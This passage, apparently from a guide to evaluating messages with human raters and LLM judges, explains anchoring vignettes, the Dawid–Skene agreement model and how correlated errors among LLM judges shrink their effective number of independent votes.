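The clerk should check both systems' messages about the same cases, because some cases are harder to explain than others. In Gao and colleagues' data, using different inputs for each system increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

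### Anchoring vignettes

Ratings can also differ because people have different standards. One taxpayer gives a 5 to any acceptable message, while another has never given more than a 4. Survey researchers adjust for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short, fixed examples that all respondents rate in addition to their own case.

Suppose two taxpayers rate the same two sample messages, one vague and one clear, and then the message each of them received:

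| Taxpayer | Vague sample | Clear sample | Own message | Position of own message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 5 | Between the samples |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 | Above both samples |

The first taxpayer gave her message a higher number than the second gave his, but the second thought more highly of his message. The office can compare the positions instead of the numbers.

This relies on two assumptions. The first is that each person applies the same standard to the samples and to their own message. Someone angry about a late refund may judge their own message more harshly than a stranger's. The second is that people understand the samples in the same way. An accountant may find the "vague" sample clear because he knows what manual review involves.

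Vignettes can correct for differences in raters' standards but not for missing knowledge. If one of the samples is false but well written, taxpayers will probably rate it as truthful, and the office can't use that rating to tell which of the taxpayers' own messages are false. Including a sample the office knows is false would still be useful, because if it averages 6 for truthfulness, the office has direct evidence that a 6 on its other messages means little.

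The same idea works for LLM judges. An office can have each new version of a judge score the same 20 messages to see whether a change in average scores comes from the messages or the judge.

### Inferring the truth from agreement

Some methods need no verified items at all. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates the true class of each item and the reliability of each rater at the same time. For messages that judges pass or fail, a common way to fit it is as follows:

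1. Take the majority verdict on each message as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each judge passes true messages and false ones, according to that guess.
3. Recalculate the probability that each message is true, giving more weight to judges who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

This can improve on a simple vote. Suppose true and false messages are equally common, one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first passes a message and the other two fail it, the odds that it is true are

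(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4

The message is therefore 80% likely to be true, although the majority failed it.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities because it assumes that judges err independently given the message's true class. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption. If it is false, the results can be badly wrong.

Suppose half of 100 messages are well written and half are clumsy, and half of each group are true. Three judges pass every well-written message and fail every clumsy one. A fourth has the case file and is always right. The first three agree on every message, so the model estimates that they are perfectly accurate. The fourth agrees with them on only half the messages, so the model estimates that its ratings are no better than guesses.

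Real LLM judges do share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average error correlation of c, the number of independent votes they are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

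When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene model was right on slightly fewer items than a simple majority vote (70.7% compared with 72.0%), but slightly more on another dataset (89.5% compared with 88.7%). The "truth" in both datasets was the majority view of 100 people, so on ambiguous items an error may only mean that a judge disagreed with most people.

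Even accurate judges can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

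The Dawid–Skene model also sorts items into separate classes, one for each point on a rating scale. *AGORA* (2026) points out that this is the wrong model if quality varies continuously, as the clarity of a message presumably does.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. In the example with four judges, a clerk who checked 20 random messages would find that the fourth judge was right on all of them and the other three were right on about half.
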